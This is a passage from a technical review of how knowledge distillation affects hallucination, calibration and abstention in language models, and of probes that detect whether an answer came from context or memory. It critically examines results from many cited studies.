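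Dankers and Raunak fine-tuned the teacher for 200 steps on 500,000 sentences before it generated the student's training data. They selected the sentences automatically, choosing those for which the teacher was confident and its output was already close to the existing translation. Students of the fine-tuned teachers had 58.9% fewer oscillatory hallucinations than ordinary students, with almost no change in translation quality. Extractive memorization fell by 23.7% on average, but the variation (±24.0) was as large as the effect. Fine-tuning the teacher on randomly chosen sentences did not reduce oscillatory hallucinations.

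A museum builder could copy this method by tuning the teacher on pages where it confidently finds the right year. But all of those pages would state a year, so the tuning might make the teacher more likely to give a year when a page doesn't state one.

### One answer or a spread of probabilities

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured whether a student's confidence matches its accuracy, which translation quality and hallucination counts don't show. They tested next-token predictions on web text. Their teachers were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4% and 0.6%. Teacher and student received the same text, so any loss of calibration had to come from the training signal or the student's limits.

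The team trained students with 198 million parameters in two ways. Those that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, while those that learned only the teacher's top choice for each token were overconfident. Increasing training from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens improved calibration in the first group and worsened it in the second.

Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "museum" 60% of the time and "gallery" 40% of the time, and the teacher's probabilities match these rates. A student trained on the full probabilities learns the same split. If the student is trained only on the teacher's top choice, its target is always "museum", so its confidence in that word approaches 100% with more training, even though the word is right only 60% of the time.

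Busbridge and colleagues found that the second group's confidence accurately reflected how often the student agreed with the teacher's top choice. The confidence of a student trained on a distilled dataset could likewise match how often its teacher would give the same answer, yet be far higher than the rate at which those answers are true.

Hard-label datasets avoid this fault if the teacher samples its answers, because hard labels then average out to soft ones over many similar examples. Sampling would also make the invented years in the museum dataset more varied, though no more accurate, so a source-visible student's probabilities would be more useful for flagging guesses.

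Training on one sampled answer per question may lose some of the teacher's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2 into a smaller version using biomedical questions. In one experiment, the students' answers to a question varied noticeably less than the teacher's. In another, where all 20 students had the same training answers and starting parameters, their answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei also trained small classifiers on hard labels, the teacher's top choices for images of handwritten digits, and the students were about as uncertain as the teacher. So hard labels don't narrow a student's output in every setting.

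Using several teacher answers per question helped a little. Students' similarity to the correct answers, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.319 after training on one answer per question and 0.353 after training on five. Cui and Pei also measured noise in the answers, this time including a model fine-tuned without a teacher. That model scored 0.505, compared with 0.678 for students trained on one answer and 0.657 for those trained on five, so using five answers left most of the extra noise that came with distillation. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current teachers.

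If soft labels preserve uncertainty, they might also reduce hallucination. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, then repeated the training from the start with an added loss that penalized differences from a larger model's probabilities. They tested the students on news summaries with three automatic measures. One scores word overlap with a reference summary, and the other two are meant to detect unsupported content. "Consistency" is a score from software that judges whether the article supports the summary. "Factual rate" comes from a classifier that uses the student's attention to the article during writing. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the heaviest use of soft labels tried for each student.

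| Student | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSum | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.3% → 87.7% | 73.8% → 76.2% | 94.8% → 93.9% | 91.2% → 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 93.8% | 79.2% → 80.9% | 80.7% → 78.0% | 59.1% → 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% → 92.5% | 76.0% → 77.6% | 89.5% → 90.2% | 71.6% → 73.6% |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, but by no more than 2.4 points. The factual rate rose in three and fell in three. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs with different training settings. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that soft labels reduce hallucination in most cases, which is too strong for results this mixed. In most of the comparisons, the students trained on ordinary labels had no help from a larger model, so the design can't separate the effect of soft labels from the effect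 of that help. The team expected soft labels to work by reducing overconfidence, but these tests don't measure the students' confidence.

### Soft labels from an overconfident teacher

Busbridge and colleagues used well-calibrated teachers, so copying the teacher's probabilities was a good way for students to learn calibration. Many teachers are less well calibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to train an 86-million-parameter student on algebra problems with five answer choices. The teacher was right 44.7% of the time but gave its chosen answer an average probability of 74.5%.

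In another experiment, the researchers derived the training labels from the teacher's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the right choice from these states, then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7% | 74.5% | +29.8 points |
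| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 26.6% | 48% | about +21 points |
| Probe | 50.3% | 52% | about +2 points |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 29.4% | 35.5% | +6.1 points |

The first student was clearly overconfident, though less so than its teacher. The second had a much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. Soft labels can pass on good or bad calibration, depending on where the probabilities come from.

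The probe had an advantage over the teacher's ordinary output because Brown and Russell trained it on the correct answers. A student of the same size trained on those answers without a teacher reached 29.3% accuracy, almost the same as the probe's student. Without a confidence figure for that baseline, it is unclear whether the probe improved calibration or the correct answers would have done so by themselves. Both students' accuracy was also low, since random guessing gets 20% on this test.

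The probe's student did not consistently beat the baseline on other tests either. Its accuracy was higher on easy science questions (75.1% against 73.5%) but lower on harder ones (50.1% against 52.3%) and on MMLU exam questions (30.7% against 31.8%). The method also requires access to the teacher's hidden states, which commercial services usually don't provide.

A teacher's probabilities can be misleading about individual answers as well as on average. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write 16 answers to each question and compared the distillation loss of right and wrong ones. Training would favor a wrong answer if its loss was lower than a right answer's. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a wrong answer had the lower loss for 65.6% of prompts from SuperGPQA, a set of difficult knowledge questions.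 Smaller teachers of 8 and 14 billion parameters did slightly better, at 59.7% and 61.5%. With Gemma models on a mathematics test, the share was about 22%.

Soft labels don't always reveal a teacher's guesses. A flat distribution over founding years would suggest that the teacher is guessing, but a teacher can also give a high probability to a year it has made up. The student would then learn to give that invented year a high probability too.

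### Privileged context and stated confidence

In the experiments above, the teacher had no information that the student lacked. Zhang and colleagues, who predict in their propositions that privileged context for the teacher leads to overconfidence, also tested how a student's stated confidence changes. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing and using a software tool.

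As in their analysis, the teacher was the same model as the student but with privileged context, and each answer ended with a stated confidence. In SDFT, the context was a correct demonstration from the dataset, while in SDPO it was one of the model's own successful attempts. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for both the answer and the confidence score. Each cell below gives mean confidence, accuracy and the overconfidence gap in points.

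| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7%, 31.0%, +58.7 | 97.2%, 49.1%, +48.1 | 93.5%, 80.6%, +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1%, 64.7%, +32.4 | 99.6%, 67.6%, +32.0 | 97.3%, 66.2%, +31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1%, 33.8%, +49.3 | 88.2%, 45.2%, +43.0 | 94.9%, 63.0%, +31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1%, 54.4%, +36.7 | 98.1%, 67.6%, +30.5 | 98.5%, 68.0%, +30.5 |

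Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. They also write that distillation widened the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy), but in their own figures the gap narrowed in all eight, sometimes by less than a point. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972, or 7.5 points, and accuracy by 18.1 points, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points.

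The students were still badly overconfident after distillation, as they had been before it. For an undistilled comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers and uses no teacher. The calibration errors (ECE) were similar. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.169 on science and 0.304 on tools after GRPO, compared with 0.157 and 0.298 after SDPO. For Olmo, it was 0.353 and 0.286 after GRPO, and 0.286 and 0.314 after SDPO. Distillation gave the lower error in three of the four cases, so these results don't show that a teacher with privileged context harms calibration more than other training for accuracy does.

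Testing students on a task they hadn't trained on gives better evidence for the prediction. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's accuracy on science questions was 32.9%, slightly below the original 33.8%, but its mean confidence had risen from 83.1% to 90.3%. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened by about 8 points. Qwen3-8B became both more accurate and more confident, and its gap stayed at about 59 points. The Olmo result suggests that confidence a student learns on one task can carry over to questions on which it has not improved.

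High average confidence can also leave a user unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right answer had a strictly higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5% after SDFT. Mean confidence was 99.6%, so most scores were presumably tied at or near the maximum. This was the worst case, but the measure improved in six of the eight comparisons.

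### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the teacher's help with the answer but basing the confidence target on the student's own accuracy. During training, the student answers each question eight times without the teacher's context, and a checker counts the right answers. If three are right, the confidence target is 3/8, or 0.375.

The method replaces the confidence score with this number in both the student's answer and the additional text in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher no longer favors a score of 1.0. Because the score comes after the answer, changing it doesn't affect the student's probabilities for the earlier words, and distillation of the reasoning proceeds almost as before. The method repeats the measurement during training so that the target can rise as the student improves.

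| Model and task | Method | Gap in points, ordinary → new target | ECE, ordinary → new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | +48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | +32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | +43.0 → +8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | +30.5 → +17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDPO | +12.9 → −3.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 |
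| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDPO | +31.1 → −5.7 | 0.298 → 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDPO | +31.9 → +22.7 | 0.286 → 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDPO | +30.5 → +11.0 | 0.314 → 0.180 |

Calibration error fell in every comparison, while accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points and rose by as much as 4.7. Two reinforcement-learning methods that penalize misplaced confidence improved calibration but reduced accuracy. On science questions, they gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.143 and 0.151, close to the 0.141 in the table, but an accuracy of 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 80.3%.

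The new target overcorrected for Qwen3-8B, which became underconfident in all four comparisons. After SDFT on science questions, it was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 38.2%. One possible reason is that the team measured success rates at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but lists 0.6 for validation. The lower temperature favors a model's likelier answers and often improves accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo remained overconfident under the same settings.

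A small gap can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Zhang and colleagues present the gap of −0.7 points for Qwen3-8B on tool use after SDFT as a notable success, but ECE was 0.228, so confidence and accuracy differed by nearly 23 points on average across the confidence bins. The student must have been too confident in some bins and not confident enough in others. A student with too little confidence in extracted answers and too much in invented ones would show this kind of cancellation, although this experiment doesn't sort answers by origin.

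The improvement only partly transferred to a new task. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and tested on science, the new target lowered ECE from 0.599 to 0.358, and the student became less confident overall. But its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one was 34.8%, compared with 35.3% after ordinary distillation.

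The method worked across model sizes. With ordinary SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all had mean confidence near 100%. With the new target, the larger and more accurate models expressed more confidence than the smaller ones. Using more than eight trial answers per question helped little more, while using fewer gave coarse targets and left the students overconfident. The extra answers require more computation during training but not when the student is used.

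For a museum builder, the main obstacle is having no checker. Zhang and colleagues had correct answers for their tasks, while the museum builder has only the teacher's years, 300 of them invented. The team also tested a version without a checker, which counts how often the student's answers agree with the answer the teacher gives when it has its additional context. This worked almost as well on science questions, with an ECE of 0.271, compared with 0.266 with the checker.

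That version relies on the teacher usually being right. For the lace museum, it would measure how often the student outputs 1968, the teacher's guess. Once the student had memorized the record, it would output that year nearly every time and learn to report almost complete confidence in an invented answer. To avoid this, the builder would have to find the true founding years of some museums, keep those museums out of the factual training, and measure the student's success rate on them. The student might then learn how reliable its recall of museums is in general, but the results on unfamiliar tasks give limited hope that it would learn which individual answers are likely to be wrong.

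### Confidence over many steps

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent can be well calibrated about each action but poorly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose it takes ten steps and is right to be 95% confident in each. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 60% if errors occur independently, but 95% if they always occur together.

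*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all points in the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The survey treats the loss of calibration in distillation as a separate problem, the "calibration-transfer gap".

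None of the distillation experiments above measured that gap over a long run. The tool-use test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but the model gives only one confidence score per response, so the test can't show whether a student that invents a fact at an early step becomes less confident in the later steps that depend on it.

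## Observations of released distilled models and of signals inside models

Researchers built the students above for experiments, but companies have also released distilled models for general use, and anyone can compare these with the models they started from. The best-known group comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose reasoning model, R1, writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written, mostly worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. Nobody has counted the invented statements in that text, so these models can show how students of such a teacher behave, but not how much of their behavior comes from invented answers.

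### Factual accuracy after distillation

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested five distilled reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, without giving the models any documents. The version of TriviaQA they used has 17,944 general-knowledge questions. SimpleQA has 4,326 harder questions, which its makers chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. Another model graded the answers.

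| Starting model → distilled model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-distilled | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B → R1-distilled | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% | −2.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-distilled | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → R1-distilled | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% | −1.7 points |
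| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% | −0.4 points |

The average fell for all five models, though the drop was modest for all but the small Llama, and two models improved on TriviaQA.

The same tests on other reasoning models suggest that accuracy can fall without training on a teacher's text. Three models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher, lost 5.6, 20.1 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA. Four models trained with both fine-tuning on reasoning text and reinforcement learning, including R1 itself, improved on both sets, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two stages in sequence reduce hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

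All four pairs improved, but only one has a proper baseline, which weakens the evidence for the full sequence. That model, GLM-Z1-32B, gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. Two others, including R1, were compared with chat models instead of the models they started from. The fourth "pair" is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off, so its gain comes from reasoning before answering rather than from any training.

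A model can also score lower on accuracy without inventing more answers. The grader could mark an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but Yao and colleagues report only the share that was correct, so a model that declined more often would look worse. Some wrong outputs contain no answer because the model repeats one flawed idea until it runs out of space. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 17.9% of a distilled Qwen model's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8% of GLM-Z1-32B's.

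One of the paper's examples does look like confident invention. When asked who founded a jazz band called the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model gave Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and said it was not entirely confident. Its final answer named Fred Hager without a hedge. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. A user who read only the final answer would not have seen the doubt or the change of name.

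### Calibration after distillation

Yao and colleagues measured calibration by asking each TriviaQA question ten times. They defined the model's confidence as the share of replies that matched the most common answer, and they reported the expected calibration error (ECE) for four pairs of models.

| Model | Reasoning training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
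| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, R1-distilled | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 |

Calibration got worse in both distilled models, but the change in accuracy was a poor guide to how much. Qwen3-14B's calibration error rose far more, although its accuracy on the same questions improved by 1.7 points. The other model lost 5.7 points of accuracy, but its calibration barely changed. ECE doesn't measure whether confidence was too high or too low, and two distilled models are too few to establish a pattern.

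Some of the controlled comparisons found that distillation can also improve calibration. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3-8B student's expected calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 0.096 to 0.034, while the share of its reasoning steps that a judge model flagged as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. After distillation, a user would have more reason to trust the student's confidence in its final answers but less reason to trust its explanations.

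### A study with the opposite result for R1

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and found more hallucination after reasoning training, whether by reinforcement learning or on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Both studies include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but R1 did better than V3 in one and worse in the other.

Differences between the tests could explain this. SimpleQA and TriviaQA reward a model for recalling facts. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and counts a non-committal reply as truthful, and HalluQA, a similar set in Chinese. In their third test, HaluEval, the model picks the correct one of two answers instead of writing its own. A model that recalls more facts but declines to answer less often could improve on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and get worse on TruthfulQA. Li and Ng did not measure how often the models declined,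 so this is only a possible explanation.

Li and Ng's baselines for the distilled models were the Instruct versions of Qwen and Llama, which their developers had already trained to answer users' questions. DeepSeek started most of its distilled models from versions without that training. A gap between a distilled model and its baseline could therefore come from the benefits of Instruct training as much as from any harm done by distillation.

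*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), compares the two studies and treats the effect of the full sequence as unsettled. Both studies found that hallucination increases in models trained only by distillation, though neither separates the teacher's inventions from other causes. Zhan and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause in their controlled experiments, which examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly after it. Made-up facts were most common among the knowledge questions, and the team attributes them to overconfidence copied from the teacher.

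### Questions with missing information

Unanswerable questions are a more direct test of invention than factual accuracy is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Some of the mathematics and science questions are ordinary exam problems with everything before the final question deleted. A model passes if it declines, asks for the missing detail or points out the problem.

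Two models fine-tuned for reasoning, the R1-distilled Llama 70B and s1.1 (based on Qwen 2.5 32B), abstained 24% less on average than the Instruct models they were built from. They often made up missing context and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. Allowing them more reasoning generally made this worse but raised their accuracy on answerable problems.

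This is better evidence of confident invention than the accuracy figures, and it uses the right baselines. But it doesn't show that invented statements in R1's text are the cause. Nearly all the training problems have answers, so a student could learn to always answer even if every solution it trained on were correct. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that its reinforcement-learning stage reduced abstention as well. Rewarding correct final answers therefore seems to be enough to make a model abstain less.

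Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, studied how small Qwen3 models, which Yao and colleagues class as distilled, get from reasoning to an answer. In one problem, a payphone call lasts 36 minutes and costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the price of the first sixteen minutes is missing. The model typically identifies the missing price within a few sentences. It then assumes a price, repeats its reasoning for thousands of tokens and gives an exact total. Qwen3-4B made up an answer in more than 40% of the cases where it had explicitly noted a missing premise.

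A student of the museum dataset could do the same with the lace museum's page, noting that it gives no year and then supplying one. But the Qwen3 models already had most of what they needed to decline, as two simple changes showed:

| Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable problems | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| With a two-sentence instruction to abstain if a problem is unanswerable | 90.3% | 74.8% |
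| After training on the payphone problem, no instruction | 87.1% | 86.1% |

For the last row, Li and Gu used a copy of the model with the instruction as the teacher and the model without it as the student. They trained the student for ten steps on the payphone problem alone. When they restored the missing price and repeated the training, the student abstained on only 45.8% of unanswerable problems, so the effect depended on the missing premise. The teacher's privileged context here is an instruction with no facts in it, so the student can learn to behave as if it had the instruction too.

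### How sure distilled models sound

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model on text from a May 2025 version of R1. A judge model scored the decisiveness of each reasoning step from 0 (very tentative) to 1 (flat assertion). They compared the distilled model with QwQ-32B, a larger model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

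| Test | Distilled 8B: accuracy | Distilled 8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76.2% | 0.67 | 82.3% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step puzzles) | 63.9% | 0.67 | 65.3% | 0.54 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62.8% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40.4% | 0.74 | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 6.3% | 0.68 | 11.2% | 0.55 |

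The distilled model's wording was as confident on HLE, where nearly all its answers were wrong, as on LegalBench, where three quarters were right. Legal reasoning may call for more tentative wording than other subjects, so comparisons between tests need some care. But the distilled model was more decisive and less accurate than QwQ-32B on every test.

The 8B model was also more decisive than the full R1 on the two tests where Gani and colleagues compared them, and its next-token probabilities were more concentrated, though R1 was more accurate. A student can thus express more certainty than its teacher in both its wording and its probabilities. The difference may reflect the 8B model's size as well as its training, since it is far smaller than R1.

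In another comparison, Gani and colleagues found the opposite change in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million reasoning traces from R1. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of the models' wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen, as they adopted R1's pattern of questioning and correcting itself. Their internal confidence showed no similar drop. An estimate based on both hidden states and token probabilities rose slightly for both models. An estimate based on token probabilities alone rose for Llama and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 for Qwen, much less than Qwen's decisiveness fell.

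Training on a teacher's text can make a student model express more doubt without lowering its internal confidence. However, Gani and colleagues scored reasoning steps rather than final answers, and their three measures of internal confidence often gave conflicting results for the same text.

### What a linear probe measures

If a model's wording doesn't reveal where an answer came from, its hidden states still might. Each is a list of numbers, often several thousand, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this list. Researchers collect hidden states from many examples with known labels, such as "read from the prompt" and "recalled from memory", and fit a weight for each number. The probe's output for a hidden state $h$ is

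$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also sorts new examples correctly, the hidden state contains information about the label in an easily readable form.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it generates text. The probe may also have detected something that merely correlates with the label, such as fame if most of the "memory" questions concern famous people.

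### Telling memory from context

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, created conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt. They first asked the model for a fact, such as Elvis Presley's citizenship, to get its answer from memory. They then added a false statement to the prompt, such as that Presley was a citizen of Japan, and asked again. They labeled the new answer contextual if it was "Japan" and parametric if it matched the original answer. They discarded all other answers.

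Their probes identified the source with up to 87% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The best result came from Pythia-1.4B, one of four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The team tested each probe on kinds of facts that were absent from its training data, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned the topic. As a check, they also probed the first word of the prompt, which comes before the false statement, and accuracy fell to chance.

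When the prompt contradicts the model's memory, though, the probe might detect the conflict and how the model resolved it, rather than where an ordinary answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. They tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

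The best probes reached an average F1 score of 0.95 to 0.96 across the two labels in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For a single label, F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some of the information needed to predict the labels, but far from all of it. Without retraining, the probes were also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other question sets, and they scored higher than Tighidet and colleagues' probes on conflicting prompts (0.77 to 0.81 against 0.64 to 0.76).

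Harder tests checked whether the probe relied on shortcuts. When a known fact came with an irrelevant passage, the probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that the prompt contained a passage. Its score fell to 0.72 when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context. A museum page that gives 1891 as the building's date could similarly mislead a probe when the question is about the museum.

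Unlike some internal measures, these probes can classify individual answers. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal states for documents in its training data with those for documents outside it. The method finds differences between the two groups on average, but can't establish whether a particular answer came from the model's prompt or its memory.

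Brink and colleagues' results suggest that a probe could separate many extracted answers from invented ones in a source-visible student, because an extracted year comes from the page and most invented years don't. The probe would help little with a source-withheld student, which produces both 1974 and 1968 from its weights. Neither study tried to separate recalled facts from guesses. Brink and colleagues also found that models made many errors even when they used the right source, and they note that a retrained model often needs a new probe.

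### Separate directions for memory and context

A single probe score runs from memory at one end to context at the other, which leaves no natural place for an answer that draws on both. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, therefore looked for two directions in the hidden states, one for each source. They split a hidden state $h$ into three parts:

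$$h = u_c\,(u_c \cdot h) + u_p\,(u_p \cdot h) + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $u_c$ is the direction for contextual knowledge and $u_p$ is the perpendicular direction for parametric knowledge. The sizes of the two products measure how much each source contributes. Answers with different mixes of sources overlapped near zero along a single direction, but using two directions separated them. The team tested this on four question sets and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

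In 83% to 96% of cases, changing the hidden states along the two directions reproduced the answer that the model gave when explicitly told to use its memory, the context or both. The directions therefore affect what the model writes, which an ordinary probe result cannot show.

Islam and colleagues report that hallucinated text aligns strongly with the memory direction, but the measured difference is small. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions with documents, memory's share of the two contributions averaged 0.54 in responses with hallucinations and 0.51 in the others, too small a difference to conclude much from one response. Steering had a clearer effect. When the team adjusted both directions, the number of responses in which a judge model found hallucinations fell from 243 to 193 out of 450. An earlier method that doesn't use these directions achieved a larger reduction. Islam and colleagues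 accept that reliance on memory is not the only cause of hallucination.

### Detecting unsupported statements

A probe can also test directly for a lack of support. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a reader model a source followed by a sentence that another model had written. They probed the reader's hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the sentence. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reader, F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles. On short stories whose last sentence might contradict an earlier one, such as a bald character going for a haircut, F1 was 0.75 with the same reader and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter reader.

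The news scores probably overstate how well the probe would work in real use. An OpenAI model wrote both the supported and unsupported sentences, with instructions to stay accurate in the first case and to add a made-up detail in the second. The different instructions may have caused differences in style that the probe could use. A teacher that fills in a missing year hasn't been told to make anything up, so its inventions may be harder to detect.

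The probe may partly measure repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it rated least hallucinated were full of repeated phrases. Pushing a small Gemma model along the probe's direction while it wrote summaries gave a hallucination rate of 86%. Pushing it hard the other way gave a rate of 35%, but 84% of those summaries repeated themselves. A repetition signal would still be useful for the museum pages, since extracted years repeat text from the page and most invented years don't.

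The high scores don't show that a model detects its own inventions, because the reader did not write the sentences it judged. The Qwen3 models' reasoning on the payphone problem is better evidence, because the same model identifies the gap and then fills it. Together with the probes for memory and context, this reasoning supports the limited conclusion that a model can carry information about where its answer came from, or about what is missing, without expressing it in the answer.

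### Whether training weakens the signal

None of these probing studies trained a model on a mixture of extracted and invented answers. The closest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who used a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a TriviaQA question, whether a model would answer correctly. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.2% for its R1-distilled version, and conclude that the distillation training had destroyed some of the model's internal information about its uncertainty.

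Those figures are probably a mistake. They are identical to the two models' scores on TriviaQA itself, and the same is true of nine of the ten probe results that Yao and colleagues published. Another result, for a model trained only by reinforcement learning, is 15.5%. Reversing the predictions of a yes-or-no probe with that score would make it 84.5% accurate, so the low score hardly shows that the information was gone. Without corrected figures, the comparison is not evidence that distillation weakens the signal.

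Training can change a model's behavior without weakening the related internal signal. Li and Gu found that their probes detected missing premises as well after the payphone training as before it, although the model had become nearly ten times less likely to override its own diagnosis. Training that instills the habit of overriding might also leave the signal intact, but nobody has tested this.

The signal improved when O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned their readers on 1,000 stories with correct endings and then fitted new probes. F1 on the story test rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and by 0.10 and 0.17 for two smaller models. Training on clean text from the same source thus made contradictions easier to detect, perhaps only because the readers had become familiar with this kind of story. The team didn't fine-tune a reader on a mixture of correct and contradictory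 endings, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixed training data weakens the signal.

There is some theoretical reason to expect the signal to survive in a source-visible student, because the student has to detect that a year is missing from the source to switch from copying to inventing. A source-withheld student's training does not reward it for storing the clock museum's 1974 differently from the lace museum's 1968.

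## Experiments with provenance tags in training data

Deleting unsupported answers can also discard whatever is useful in them. A builder can instead keep every example, record or estimate its origin, and add a marker for that origin to the student's input during training. Anyone who later uses the student puts the marker for reliable text in the prompt.

In theory, a provenance tag lets even a student that isn't shown the source match its confidence to whether each answer was extracted or invented, but only if someone can supply the right tag with each new question.

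### Museum records with tags

Suppose the museum dataset also has a field for the entry fee. The clock museum's page lists a founding year but no fee, so the teacher makes up 5 euros. The lace museum's page lists free entry but no founding year, so the teacher makes up 1968. The builder could mark these records at three levels.

| Level | Marker in the clock museum's input | Marker in the lace museum's input |
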